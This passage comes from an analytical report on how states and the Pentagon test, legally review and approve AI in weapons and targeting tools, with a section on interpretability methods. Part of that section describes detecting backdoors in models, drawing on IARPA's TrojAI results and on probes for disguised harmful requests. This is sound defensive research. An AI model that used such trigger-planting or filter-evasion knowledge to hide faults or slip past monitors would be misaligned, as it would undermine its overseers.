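The 30 minutes might come from a calculation. Suppose the safety case assumes that the munition meets at most 20 civilian vehicles. A reconnaissance picture shows 8, and a road brings in 24 more an hour. The total reaches 20 after

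(20 − 8) ÷ 24 = 0.5 hours.

The timer has to start when the drone takes the picture, not when the munition launches. If the launch is 20 minutes late, only 10 minutes of searching remain.

Some conditions cannot become requirements on this munition. The law protects soldiers who surrender, but the network only labels vehicles, so it has no label for a crew waving a white flag. The reviewer would instead have to restrict where commanders use mode B, for example by forbidding it where enemy units are surrendering.

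A bus poses a similar problem, because it can become a lawful target if it is carrying soldiers to the front, and the network cannot tell that bus from one full of commuters. The ICRC (2026) recommends that a future treaty restrict autonomous weapons to targeting objects that are military by nature, and prohibit autonomous weapons designed or used to target people directly. The first restriction suits a network that recognises vehicles, since a tank is military by nature.

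### Difficulties in reviewing a learned component

Governments have begun comparing how they conduct these legal reviews. *Advancing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Wolf, Sanders and colleagues, 2024) summarises a meeting in Sydney attended by experts from eight states. *Progressing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) describes a later meeting in Geneva, where government experts presented their national practices.

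One difficulty is that the reviewer may depend on the developer's own tests. Buchan says reviewers need not be engineers, but they must understand the training process, the test results and the weapon's likely effects. When a private company has built the weapon, they may have to consult that company, which is also the seller.

As the Chinook Mk 3 showed, access is easiest to secure in the purchase contract. A 2026 briefing by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), listed by UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, treated procurement as the stage at which states carry out legal reviews and specify how people will interact with a weapon. A foreign buyer may have less leverage. According to an automatic UN transcript, Türkiye said at the UN talks that the talks' report should not be read as requiring anyone to share source code or training data.

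Retraining raises the question of when an approved weapon becomes a new one. The December 2025 draft called for a review of modifications with a "significant" impact on how a weapon finds and attacks targets, or on its expected effects. Stop Killer Robots, a campaign for a treaty, wanted to delete "significant", saying it could be interpreted too loosely. Britain preferred "material", which it considered more familiar in legal reviews. *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic United Nations transcript, records the exchange.

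Testers have to measure how retraining changes a network's errors, and an average error rate can hide the change. Suppose they have 20,000 pictures of civilian vehicles, 1,000 of them buses. The old network mistakes 10 vehicles for tanks, including one bus. The retrained network mistakes only 5, all buses. The overall error rate has halved, but the rate for buses has risen fivefold. Five mistakes are too few to be sure of the cause, but they justify testing more buses before the lawyer signs the review.

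As with senior review, the first approval could state which changes require a new review, such as a higher error rate for any class of civilian vehicle.

Human-machine interaction is difficult to review because the lawyer also has to assess people's behaviour. Lawand says that nobody can assess a weapon in isolation from its expected method of use. If the approval of mode B assumes that operators abort nine out of ten wrong dives, the review has to cover their screens, training and workload. The December 2025 draft called for understandable interfaces and for measures against automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it. If the army later has each operator watch four munitions instead of one, operators might abort far fewer wrong dives even though the munition is unchanged. A rule that requires a new review only when the weapon is modified could miss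 this.

Some tools may escape review because they do not look like weapons. The ICRC does not class a decision-support system as an autonomous weapon if a human makes the decision. Article 36 may still apply, because it also covers "means or methods of warfare", which the ICRC reads to include the way armed forces use weapons. An unarmed drone that sends target locations to an artillery battery could therefore need review as part of a method of warfare. Buchan notes that the treaty's drafters did not define its key terms, and states disagree about its scope.

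SIPRI (2025) warns that states may be missing a chance to connect the talks on autonomous weapons with wider discussions of military AI. Lawyers already have some experience with software. Vestner, in *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms*, looks to reviews of cyber weapons for guidance on AI systems.

### The dispute over predictability

The December 2025 draft would have prohibited the use of an autonomous weapon if its effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as humanitarian law requires. Supporters of strict rules think opaque components make this requirement especially hard to meet. The ICRC is concerned that increasingly complex AI can make the effects of autonomous weapons harder to predict. Stop Killer Robots argues that understanding those effects adequately depends partly on explainability. The opposing argument is that armies have always approved weapons based on tested reliability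 and should treat a network with a low enough error rate the same way.

The demand for foreseeable effects has to be about the range of likely effects and how often each occurs, because requiring foresight of each attack's exact result would be too strict. Gunners don't know exactly where the next shell will land, but they know the spread, for instance that half the shells land within 100 metres of the aim point, and a commander can use that to keep fire away from a village. An opaque network can in principle meet this demand, because testers can measure error rates without understanding the weights.

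Understanding how a weapon works also does not make it lawful. The mechanism of a pressure mine is well understood, but the mine will explode under a child as readily as under a soldier.

The comparison with older weapons also has a weakness. A shell that misses usually lands near its aim point, and gunners can use physics to calculate how the spread grows with distance or wind. A network's mistakes may depend instead on the kind of vehicle, so they need not cluster around anything the commander can see on a map.

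Suppose one model of bus made up 1 in 1,000 of the civilian vehicles in the tests, and the network labelled it as a tank every time but made no other mistakes. Its measured error rate would be 1 in 1,000. In a region where that bus makes up 1 in 20 civilian vehicles, the error rate would be 1 in 20, or 50 times higher. Every munition running the same network would make the same mistake. The measured rate would be accurate for the test vehicles, but a commander in that region would also need to know that the network mislabels this bus.

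Test results are good evidence of a weapon's reliability when the test conditions match its intended use. For other conditions, the reviewer needs another reason to expect the same behaviour, and an explanation of what the network responds to could provide one. If developers could show that the network responds to gun barrels and not to desert sand, tests in the desert would be better evidence of how the weapon would perform in a town. Without such a reason, the reviewer should approve the weapon only for the conditions in which it was tested.

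Australia took a position close to this at the UN talks, saying that a system should be predictable and explainable enough to inform human judgment and ensure that its effects comply with the law. This is sensible, but it leaves each state to decide how predictable and explainable a system must be.

According to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, another automatic transcript, Russia argued that autonomous weapons can significantly reduce the harm of their use. Mode B might kill fewer civilians than shelling the same area. That comparison is relevant because attackers must choose weapons with a view to minimising civilian harm. But it is valid only if somebody has measured the munition's error rate in that area, and it cannot justify using a weapon there if that use would be unlawful anyway.

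### What the UN talks say after November 2026

The UN expert group works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The group decides by consensus, so one state can block a text. It adopted its final report on 4 September 2026, after three years of talks.

In the last week, delegations argued over the wording on testing and explainability. Ukraine wanted tests based on simulations that reproduce the actual circumstances of use. Britain replied that simulations might be unnecessary if a state could establish a weapon's performance in other ways. Britain also wanted the text to require that a system's behaviour be explainable to the people making decisions about it. On 3 September the chair reworded a passage on ensuring understanding to say that systems "can be understood", because actual understanding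 is hard to ensure (automatic United Nations transcript).

The final report is weaker than these drafts. Human Rights Watch (2026) reports that the text no longer mentions predictability, reliability, explainability, traceability, or design and development, and blames states including Russia and the United States. According to the chair's summary, the report still requires that people can understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects. An army could arguably meet this requirement for the munition with a good table of error rates, even if nobody could explain the network. Losing the reference to design and development may matter as much, because developers choose the training data at that stage.

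The text that states were about to adopt on 4 September also still included legal reviews. Türkiye, which is not a party to the Protocol, stated for the record that each state would conduct them according to its own existing obligations. The chair recorded that the report's description of an autonomous weapon depends on what a system can do, not on what it was designed for. A munition with both modes would therefore fit the description even if its makers intended it mainly for mode A.

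By then, 76 states, including a majority of the treaty's parties, supported negotiating binding rules, but the review conference in November did not agree to do so. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate". Early on 21 November, states settled on a mandate to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without the earlier reference to prohibitions and restrictions. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) also attributes the outcome to American and Russian opposition.

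The planned instrument has no settled legal status, and Løvold says its content is also unclear. Parties to the Protocol must still review the munition under Article 36, but each government decides how many buses to test it on and how much of the network's behaviour somebody has to explain.

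## Generative models and decision-support tools

Senior review, airworthiness approval and legal review apply to weapons or aircraft. But commanders also use software that is not part of any weapon to help choose targets, and some of it now includes a language model, a neural network trained to continue text. Two exclusions in Pentagon policy leave few rules specific to these tools.

### What the two exclusions leave out

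Manual 5000.101 sets the Pentagon's rules for operational tests of AI, but it excludes reinforcement learning, generative AI "and other advanced types of AI". Generative AI produces new text, pictures or code instead of choosing from a fixed list of labels, and language models are the best-known kind. The Pentagon promised to update the manual when test procedures for these methods mature, but set no date. Its general test policy still applies, but testers have no procedures specific to these systems.

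Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, the policy behind senior review, does not apply to autonomous and semi-autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems". It therefore does not normally cover decision-support tools, which give a person information or advice.

| System | Manual 5000.101 | Directive 3000.09 |
|---|---|---|
| The munition's vehicle recogniser | Covered | Covered |
| The same recogniser on an unarmed drone | Covered | Not covered |
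| A pilot program trained by reinforcement learning, on an armed drone | Not covered | Covered |
| A language model that suggests targets to an officer | Not covered | Not covered |

Suppose the officer who marks the munition's search area in mode B first asks a language model to read a day's reconnaissance reports and suggest where to search. The model overlooks a report of heavy traffic, so the officer marks an area with 200 civilian vehicles instead of the 20 assumed in the safety case. The network mistakes 1 in 2,000 of them for the tank, and the operator aborts nine out of ten wrong dives. The share of searches that end in an attack on a civilian vehicle is then

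200 × 1/2,000 × 1/10 = 1/100,

which is ten times the limit. The munition passed senior review and works exactly as its tests predicted, but neither policy required anyone to review the tool that misled the officer.

Both exclusions have sensible reasons. Nobody has worked out the procedures testers would need to follow, and a directive covering everything that informs an attack would also cover maps and weather forecasts.

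CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a July 2026 analysis from a Washington think tank, proposes expanding the definition of an autonomous weapon system to include software that selects targets and commands weapons. This would include a program that independently sends drones to attack. But the proposed definition still requires the system to act without further human intervention, so it would probably not cover the officer's language model.

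Neither gap appears to have closed as of early December 2026. The update to the directive, due in September, and the standard test methods for national-security AI that the White House ordered by 3 October do not appear to be public. The order allows for classified test methods, so some may exist in secret. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that Senator Ruben Gallego asked what the Pentagon was doing to prevent hasty changes to the directive from causing unintended harm to Americans and allies.

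### Why a language model is harder to test

Testers can score a munition's image recogniser because every test picture has a correct label. Decision-support tools are harder to score because a question such as "Where should we search?" may have several good answers, and experts may disagree about them. Testers can ask narrower questions instead, such as which of 30 reports mention civilians, but then they learn less about the advice officers will request.

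The model's answer can also change when someone rewords the question or even repeats it, because language models usually choose words partly by chance. Suppose testers collect 100 sets of reports, word the question five ways for each set, and ask each version five times. They get 2,500 answers, but these cover only 100 situations. As with video frames from one flight, a model that handles a situation correctly once will probably do so again. If all 2,500 answers are right, testers can cautiously conclude that the model fails in fewer than about 3% of situations.

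Users can also change the task. An officer with a tool for summarising reports can ask it to rank targets instead, without installing anything. An approval therefore has to state which uses it covers, and somebody has to check that users keep to them.

Code is an easier case because people can read it, even when the model that wrote it is opaque. According to Harper (2026), in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*, the Pentagon's guidance on "Accelerated Mission Software", in force since 8 September 2026, sets procedures for developing software with AI assistance. If a language model writes the munition's arming rule and puts "or" where the requirement has "and", the usual coverage tests will catch the mistake just as they would catch a programmer's.

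### New models within 30 days

In the Department of War's current AI strategy memo (2026), signed on 9 January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's chief AI office to arrange for vendors' latest models to reach troops within 30 days of public release, and made this a "primary procurement criterion". By comparison, Microsoft took 18 months to make OpenAI's GPT-4 available in its Top Secret government cloud, according to Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD’s AI Acceleration Strategy* (2026).

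The strategy includes GenAI.mil, a service meant to give three million military and civilian staff access to commercial models. Another project, Agent Network, is developing AI agents, which can carry out a series of steps by themselves, for uses "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the sequence from finding a target to striking it.

Newer models are often better, so keeping an old one also has drawbacks. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said that the department had historically not deployed AI to its full potential, according to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. But a model that is better on average can be worse at a particular task. Retraining the munition's network, for example, halved its overall errors but made it worse at recognising buses.

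The memo sets one 30-day deadline for all uses. That is enough time to test a new model on a stored set of questions, but probably not to watch officers use it in a series of exercises. A reasonable policy would let office workers have the new model after 30 days and make targeting staff wait for more tests.

The services already struggle to move that fast. Before software can run on a military network, officials must grant an authority to operate, which usually takes three to six months or longer (Courtney 2026, in *The AI Acquisition Nexus*). The Army may need a separate assessment for devices in the field. The authorization process mainly tests whether software is secure enough for the network, so a language model could pass and still give bad advice about targets.

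Hegseth also created a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive requirements not set by statute. Manual 5000.101 is department policy, so the board could presumably waive parts of it, but not the operational tests that Congress requires. The memo lists "test and evaluation and certification" in a sentence about eliminating "blockers". This could mean removing whatever slows testing down or cutting back the tests themselves, and the Department of War does not explain which.

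### The slower timetable in section 1533

Congress has required a broader check that does include generative AI. Section 1533 of the defence act for fiscal year 2026 sets up a team, led by the chief AI officer, to write a standard framework for assessing the Pentagon's AI models. The framework must cover performance, documentation, testing, security and ethical principles. Congress set no pass marks. Basumallik and colleagues find this understandable because fixed marks could soon be out of date, but they criticise the lack of guidance on terms such as "governance structures".

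| Deadline | What is due |
|---|---|
| 1 June 2026 | The team exists |
| 1 January 2027 | Officials have named leads for specialised areas |
| 1 June 2027 | The framework is complete |
| 1 January 2028 | The team has assessed the major systems in use |
| 31 December 2030 | The team closes |

AI companies release new models many times a year. If a vendor released a model on 1 June 2026 and the Pentagon met its 30-day target, troops would have it by 1 July, but the assessment might not come until 18 months later. If the vendor released a new version every three months, it would have released six more by the end of 2027, and troops should by then be using one of them.

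The team could deal with this by assessing a use instead of a particular model. For example, it could write a set of questions about civilian traffic that every new model must answer before officers use it to choose search areas. The framework would then stay useful when the model changed. Because section 1533 is a statute, the Barrier Removal Board cannot waive it.

The duty to assess covers only "major" systems and excludes those used only for research, development or testing. According to Basumallik and colleagues, a system is major if it has at least 500 users a year in the department. The duty would therefore cover a chatbot that helps thousands of clerks write emails but not a targeting assistant used by 40 officers. The threshold keeps the workload manageable, but the number of users is a poor guide to how much harm a tool could do. Congress could extend the duty to any system that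 helps select targets, however few people use it.

In the same act, Congress also requires protections against threats such as data poisoning and tampering. These matter for targeting tools, but a model can overlook a report even if nobody has tampered with it.

### Testing a model that the military rents

A military has less control over a model it rents than over a munition it buys. Typically, the vendor keeps the weights, and the user sends text and receives an answer. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) examined 13 purchases by four federal agencies and found that most of the 44 contracts and agreements behind them were for services. The auditors saw good reasons for this, since AI needs continuing support and checks.

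Renting a model affects most kinds of evidence about it. Testers can still measure how often it gives wrong answers, but without the weights they cannot examine its internals. If they also cannot see the training data, they have to take the vendor's word that their test data are independent of it. A model that has already seen the test questions may do much better on them than on new ones.

Test material can leak when testers send reports to a vendor's computers, so the contract should forbid the vendor to train on them. Running the model on a government network would reduce this risk, but would not necessarily give testers permission to inspect the weights.

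An unannounced update is another danger, since the test results apply only to the old version. In June 2026 the White House ordered agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can materially modify an AI system that troops depend on unless the government knows and approves. The government could check compliance with a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the model's weights that changes if any weight changes. Comparing hashes would show whether the version in use is the one that testers examined, without revealing the weights. Someone trustworthy would have to compute the hash on the computer that runs the model.

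The same order says that no company should be able to disable such a system. This protects troops from losing a tool during an operation, but a vendor who discovers a dangerous fault could not switch the model off. Contracts should therefore require vendors to report such faults at once and name an official who can suspend the model.

Officials find these terms hard to write. Staff on Maven, a programme that uses AI to analyse intelligence, told GAO that they struggled to decide which data and intellectual-property rights they needed. They held a two-day meeting with lawyers, programme staff and contracting officers, and still wanted more training. The Pentagon was not systematically collecting lessons from its AI purchases, though it agreed to start. In July 2025 it signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with four leading AI companies, using a procedure outside the normal purchasing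 rules. GAO has found that such agreements are more flexible but may be less transparent.

A military can avoid some of these problems by using an open-weight model, which anyone can download, inspect and keep unchanged. The military would still usually lack the training data. The Pentagon has fewer models to choose from because the 2026 act bans some foreign AI products, including DeepSeek's.

Courtney suggests a standard "AI bill of materials", a list of what went into a model, and a certification system with different levels of assurance. Shared standards could save work, since one service's testers are not currently required to accept another's results.

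If a vendor admits outside auditors, they may see parts of the company that military testers cannot. They could help the Pentagon by checking, for example, that the vendor keeps military test questions out of its training data and records which version of a model each customer receives. But a vendor with sound internal controls can still supply a model that gives bad advice about targets, so the Pentagon would still have to run its own tests. If it wants to rely on the audits, its contracts should give it access to the results.

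### What the dispute with Anthropic shows about reliability

In his January memo, Hegseth ordered officials to add "any lawful use" wording to all contracts for AI services by 8 July. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for domestic mass surveillance. In February and March the Pentagon responded with what the Arms Control Association calls "unprecedented coercive actions" against the company.

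As part of Anthropic's case, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in a public statement in February that frontier AI systems were not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons. That may well be right, but it is too general for an approver to use. The White House defines reliability as performing as required, without failure, "under given conditions", so a claim about it has to specify a task and conditions. Neither side appears to have published error rates for a particular weapon.

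The "any lawful use" wording lets the government decide how to use the model, but the government still needs to know whether the model works. It may also need test results to know whether a use is lawful.

The Pentagon has a fair point that a company should not control military operations through its terms of service. CSIS wants the government to own the software that coordinates drones, partly to protect the software from "CEO-level decisions". But the vendor may know its model's faults better than anyone else. Contracts could require the vendor to disclose those faults and leave the decision to an official who has to answer the vendor's concerns in writing.

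A ban on "fully autonomous weapons" is also hard to apply because, as Just Security points out, people disagree about what "autonomous weapons" means. In mode B, the munition selects its own target, but an operator may be watching, ready to abort. Anthropic and the Pentagon could both accept the ban and still disagree about whether it covers mode B.

### Maven and the Minab school strike

The US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, led to a dispute about the role of decision-support tools in a strike that killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. American forces reportedly used Palantir's Maven system to help them strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Press reports citing American officials blame the school strike on outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. By 26 November the Pentagon had not released its findings.

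Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. The public record does not show whether Maven proposed the school as a target, whether Claude processed any information about it, who saw the warnings, or how much time anyone spent checking. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, but many people may have worked in parallel. Fifty people each working eight hours and dividing the targets among them would have had 24 minutes per target. Staff may also have prepared some targets long before the war.

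At a congressional hearing in September, witnesses warned that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Official standards for human control are loosely worded. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional-development site, lists Britain's "appropriate human oversight" and NATO's "appropriate levels of judgment and care". Forty-two states prefer "meaningful human control". An officer who approves a target after ten seconds might meet any of these standards or none, depending on who interprets them.

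### Which review would have covered the alleged failure

If the press accounts are right, staff relied on a tool that presented outdated intelligence about the building. Senior review would not have covered that tool if a person chose each target. Testing the missile would not have revealed the problem either, because a missile that hits the coordinates it receives is working correctly.

A legal review might have covered the tool as part of a method of warfare, but states disagree about whether reviews extend that far. Section 1533 would probably apply to Maven if it has at least 500 users, but the assessments are not due until 2028. They are also meant for AI models, and a model can accurately describe an old picture of a building that has since become a school.

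Military Standard 882E could cover the hazard, since it now includes civilian harm. Safety engineers would ask whether staff have independent ways to check a proposed target, because five approvals amount to one check if all five people consult the same outdated database.

An operational test of the whole system, including its users, would have been the most direct way to find the problem. Manual 5000.101 requires testers to evaluate how people work with AI systems that are not weapons, but it excludes any generative model inside those systems. In March 2026, after the war began, the Pentagon made Maven a program of record, which gives it a formal place in the department's plans and budget. An operational test is more important now that Maven is, according to CSIS, effectively the backbone of the Pentagon's effort to connect the services' sensors and weapons.

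Testers could prepare 1,000 proposed targets, including 50 based on outdated information, and count how many of those 50 the staff reject. If the staff catch 45, the other five would lead to strikes on the wrong places. Testers could then repeat the exercise with different targets and a tenth of the daily workload. If the staff caught nearly all the outdated entries at the slower pace, the approver could limit how many targets the staff may process in a day.

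## What interpretability methods can and cannot show about a model

Tests can show how often the munition's network labels a bus as a tank, but not why. The reason matters most when an army wants to use the network somewhere nobody has tested it, because a network that has learned to recognise mud instead of tanks may fail on a dry road. Analysts can use interpretability methods to look for the reason by examining how the network turns a picture into a label.

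### Explanations for operators and inspection by approvers

Military documents that call for explainable AI mostly concern the operator, who watches the munition dive and has a few seconds to decide whether to trust one label. The Pentagon's test manual, for instance, includes the question of whether operators can interpret what a system does. Much of the recent research is more useful to the approver, who wants to know what the network will respond to wherever troops use it. The methods are slow and require access to the weights, but an approver may have weeks, thousands of pictures and a copy of the weights.

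DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, began a programme on explainable AI in 2017. Its user studies had 12,700 participants, according to Turek's DARPA presentation *Explainable AI (XAI)*. People preferred systems that explained their decisions, but explanations improved their performance only when the task was hard enough for the help to matter. Explanations were more useful when the AI was wrong, and the effort of interpreting them could make people perform worse. Turek does not give the size of these effects.

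In one DARPA project, radiologists saw example images chosen to explain how an algorithm diagnosed collapsed lungs. They could predict the algorithm's answer better than they could predict the patient's condition. Someone can therefore understand a model fairly well and still not know when it is right.

An explanation can also raise an operator's trust without making decisions more accurate. Suppose the munition's video display outlines the pixels that most influenced the label "tank". When the network mislabels a bus, the outline may fit the bus neatly, because the network was responding to the bus. If this reassures operators and they abort fewer wrong dives, the munition will hit more civilian vehicles. Testers could check for this by running the staged wrong dives with and without the outline.

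### Heat maps

A heat map colours each pixel according to its influence on the label. One common formula multiplies the pixel's brightness by the slope of the score, meaning how fast the score changes as the pixel gets brighter. This is quick to compute, but it can miss an influence completely. The two-neuron network used earlier to explain proofs is an example:

y = max(0, x) − max(0, x − 1).

At x = 2 the output is 1 and the slope is 0, so the formula assigns x no influence. But x is the only input, and lowering it to 0 would lower the output to 0.

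A method called integrated gradients fixes this by averaging the slope along a path from a baseline input to the real one. From a baseline of 0, the slope is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so the influence of x is

(2 − 0) × 0.5 = 1,

which is the whole change in the output. From a baseline of 1.5, however, the answer is 0 again. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, which describes a US intelligence programme on sabotaged models, warn that results depend heavily on this choice. For a photograph, the baseline might be a black image or an average of many images, and neither is obviously correct.

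Some popular heat-map methods also fail a basic check, in which researchers replace the network's trained weights with random numbers and draw the map again. The network has then lost everything it learned, so the map should change completely. With these methods it barely changes, because it mostly traces the edges in the picture. Such a map could outline a tank clearly and still show almost nothing about the network. Other methods pass, so an approver should ask for the result of this check before looking at any maps.

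Even a good saliency map shows only where the influential pixels are, not what the network responds to in them. If the map highlights the pixels around a turret, the network could be responding to the turret's shape, colour or shadow.

Heat maps can still reveal that a network relies on a bad shortcut. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, an essay on stories about networks that learned the wrong thing, describes a 2016 experiment in which Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a network to tell wolves from dogs by the snow in the picture. They then showed people which parts of the pictures had influenced the network. Almost all of them identified the snow, and their trust in the network fell.

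### Radar classifiers that used the background

The essay is mainly about a more famous story, in which an army trained a network to find tanks and found that it had learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones. In other versions the clue is the time of day or how the film was developed. The essay describes a years-long search that found no original source. The story probably grew out of a question that the computer scientist Edward Fredkin asked at a conference in the 1960s about early research on detecting tanks.

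Researchers have documented the same problem in radar images. Synthetic aperture radar makes pictures of the ground from radio echoes, in any weather and at night. Since the late 1990s, researchers have tested vehicle recognition on MSTAR, a public set of these pictures showing ten military vehicles, and networks now get about 99% right. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, blanked out the middle of every picture, including the vehicle, and trained a network on the remaining border. The network still identified the right vehicle 73.3% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. On a newer set with 40 types of civilian vehicle, a network that never saw the vehicles got 63.3% right, compared with 2.5% for guessing.

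These figures show that the background reveals which vehicle is in the picture, but not that a network trained on whole pictures uses it. Belloni and colleagues, whose experiment Shaya cites, came closer to showing that. When they removed the background from pictures given to an already trained network, its accuracy fell from 98% to 33%. Removing the vehicle instead lowered it to 27%. Some of the drop to 33% may have occurred because a vehicle without a background looks unlike any training picture. But Heiligers and Huizing also found, using heat maps, that a network with 97.6% accuracy relied on the background for six of the ten vehicles.

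Shaya also trained networks on bare soil and sandstone and tested them in factory, urban and woodland scenes.

| What the network saw in training and testing | Accuracy on the training scenes | Accuracy on new scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Whole picture | 96.8% | 22.8% |
| Background only | 75.6% | 6.9% |
| Vehicle only | 94.7% | 30.8% |

In the new scenes, the network trained on vehicle-only pictures was more accurate than the one trained with backgrounds, so training with backgrounds had reduced accuracy there. But the vehicle-only network also lost most of its accuracy, so the background explains only part of the failure. (The vehicle-only pictures did include some ground close to the vehicle.) An approver who found and fixed the background problem could still have a network that fails in towns.

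An ordinary accuracy score doesn't show how much a classifier relies on the background. Shaya compared a standard network with one that its developers had first trained on about 180,000 radar pictures. Both scored 99.1% on whole MSTAR pictures, but the second scored 79.2% from the border alone, about six points more than the first. Shaya recommends publishing background-only and vehicle-only scores next to any accuracy figure. *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* (2023) suggests another measure, the background's contribution to the classifier's decisions. A military could ask for Shaya's two scores now, because they don't require inspecting the weights.

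### Probes

A probe is a simple formula that reads a concept, such as snow, from the network's internal activity. The activity of one layer is a list of numbers, h. To build a snow probe, an analyst records h for many pictures with snow and many without, and averages each group to get μ₁ and μ₀. The simplest probe uses the difference between the averages:

w = μ₁ − μ₀, and a new picture's score is w · h.

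The dot means multiplying the matching numbers in the two lists and adding the results. Suppose a layer has two neurons, with average activity (4, 1) for snow and (1, 3) for no snow. Then w is (3, −2). A new picture with activity (3, 1) scores 3 × 3 − 2 × 1 = 7. The midpoint of the two averages scores 3.5, so if the analyst uses that as the threshold, the probe classifies the picture as snow.

Reese and colleagues tested such probes on 40 language models containing planted triggers, which are phrases that make a model give a fixed response. The probes had to detect when a trigger was taking effect. Each probe's score was the chance that it would rank a random triggered text above a random normal text, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The median score was 0.993 with the best layer chosen for each trigger.

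The experiment also showed that a probe can seem to give evidence about a model's behaviour when it is only detecting a word in the input. At first, probes worked well even on the raw input, before the model had processed it, because they could detect the last word of the trigger. When the researchers added that word to the normal texts, probes on the raw input did no better than guessing, while probes on later layers still did well.

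The researchers could label their examples because they knew every trigger in advance. An analyst cannot build a probe for a problem that nobody has thought of. A probe also shows only that the information is present, and the munition's network might represent snow without this affecting the label. To test whether the information affects the label, the analyst can subtract some of w from the activity and see whether the label changes. If subtracting "mud" turns many "tank" labels into "truck", while subtracting a random list of numbers of the same size changes almost none, the network was probably using the mud to choose its labels.

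### Dictionaries of features

Analysts would like a list of everything the network responds to, including things they never thought to look for. Listing the neurons does not provide one, because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is an additional network that tries to break the activity into more meaningful parts, called features. It approximates the activity as

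h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … ,

where b is a fixed list of numbers, each d is the pattern of activity that belongs to one feature, and each f is the strength of that feature in the present picture. The training program favours accurate approximations but penalises using many features at once, so nearly all the f values are zero for any one picture. The result resembles a dictionary with thousands of entries and no definitions. The analyst has to guess what each feature means from the pictures that activate it.

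Reese and colleagues report an attempt to find a planted fault by comparing the features active in two question-answering models, one clean and one with a fault triggered by the word "playfully". Researchers built a dictionary of 16,384 features for each layer of both models. Some features had plausible meanings, such as words about quantity or music. If a feature had captured the fault, the trigger should have activated a noticeably different set of features in the faulty model than in the clean one. The sets differed at several layers, but they also differed for harmless texts, so the researchers could not conclude that they had found the fault.

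In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared dictionaries with ordinary probes for detecting harmful requests to a language model, including requests disguised with tricks absent from the training examples. Ordinary probes were nearly perfect, even on the new tricks. A probe limited to one dictionary feature failed to fit even the training examples. A probe with about 20 features could fit them, but it did distinctly worse than an ordinary probe on the new tricks. The dictionary's approximation had also lost some of the relevant information.

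Because of this and similar work elsewhere, the team gave basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. It did not call them useless, and part of its reasoning was that nobody has a list of a language model's true features to compare a dictionary with. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) avoided that problem by using artificial data whose true features they knew, and the dictionaries recovered only 9% of those features. An analyst who found no entry for mud in a dictionary of the munition's network therefore could not conclude that the network ignores mud.

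The most encouraging result for an approver is that Smith and colleagues used dictionaries to find flaws in their own data. Their harmful and harmless examples differed by accident in formatting, such as whether a request ended in brackets, and a probe could have learned those differences instead of harmfulness. Finding a similar flaw in the munition's training pictures would be very useful. But Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, got similar results with simpler methods, so an approver should not insist on a dictionary if an easier search of the data would be enough.

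### Tracing the steps between features

Tracing tries to show how features in one layer contribute to features in later layers and finally to the label. The analyst multiplies the strength of each feature by the weight of its connection to the next step. Suppose three features contribute to the score for "tank":

| Feature | Strength | Connection | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long thin tube | 2 | 1.5 | 3 |
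| Track links | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Mud | 4 | 0.5 | 2 |

The total score is 7. If the munition attacks when the score is above 6, this trace implies that it would not have attacked the same vehicle on clean ground, where the score would be 5.

A trace of this sort is a prediction, and the analyst can test it by setting the mud feature to zero in the real network and running the picture again. If the score drops to about 5, the trace was probably right. If it drops only to 6.8, the trace is wrong or incomplete, perhaps because other parts of the network carry the same information. Faults in the dictionary also affect the trace, since a feature missing from the dictionary cannot appear in it. Because each trace explains only one picture, the analyst needs many traces to learn whether mud matters often.

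### Searching for planted triggers

Explanations of a model's behaviour are hard to score because nobody knows the correct one in advance. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies, avoided this problem by planting faults in models. Its TrojAI programme, which started in 2020, produced 19,264 models. About half contained a trojan, a hidden fault that takes effect when a particular trigger appears. A trojan in the munition's network might make it classify any vehicle with a certain sticker as a tank. Research teams wrote software to detect the faulty models, and a government laboratory ran more than two dozen rounds of tests on models the teams had never seen.

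Reese and colleagues describe two main approaches. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the weights without running the model, which is fast but works poorly on large models. Trigger inversion takes each label in turn and searches for a small change that would make the network apply that label to many different pictures. If a tiny patch makes the network label every picture a tank, while every other label needs a large change, the network is suspect.

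The best trigger-inversion scores in some of the rounds were as follows, again with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect.

| Round | Models in the test | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| Image classification, June 2020 | 100 | 0.91 |
| Image classification, February 2021 | 288 | 0.93 |
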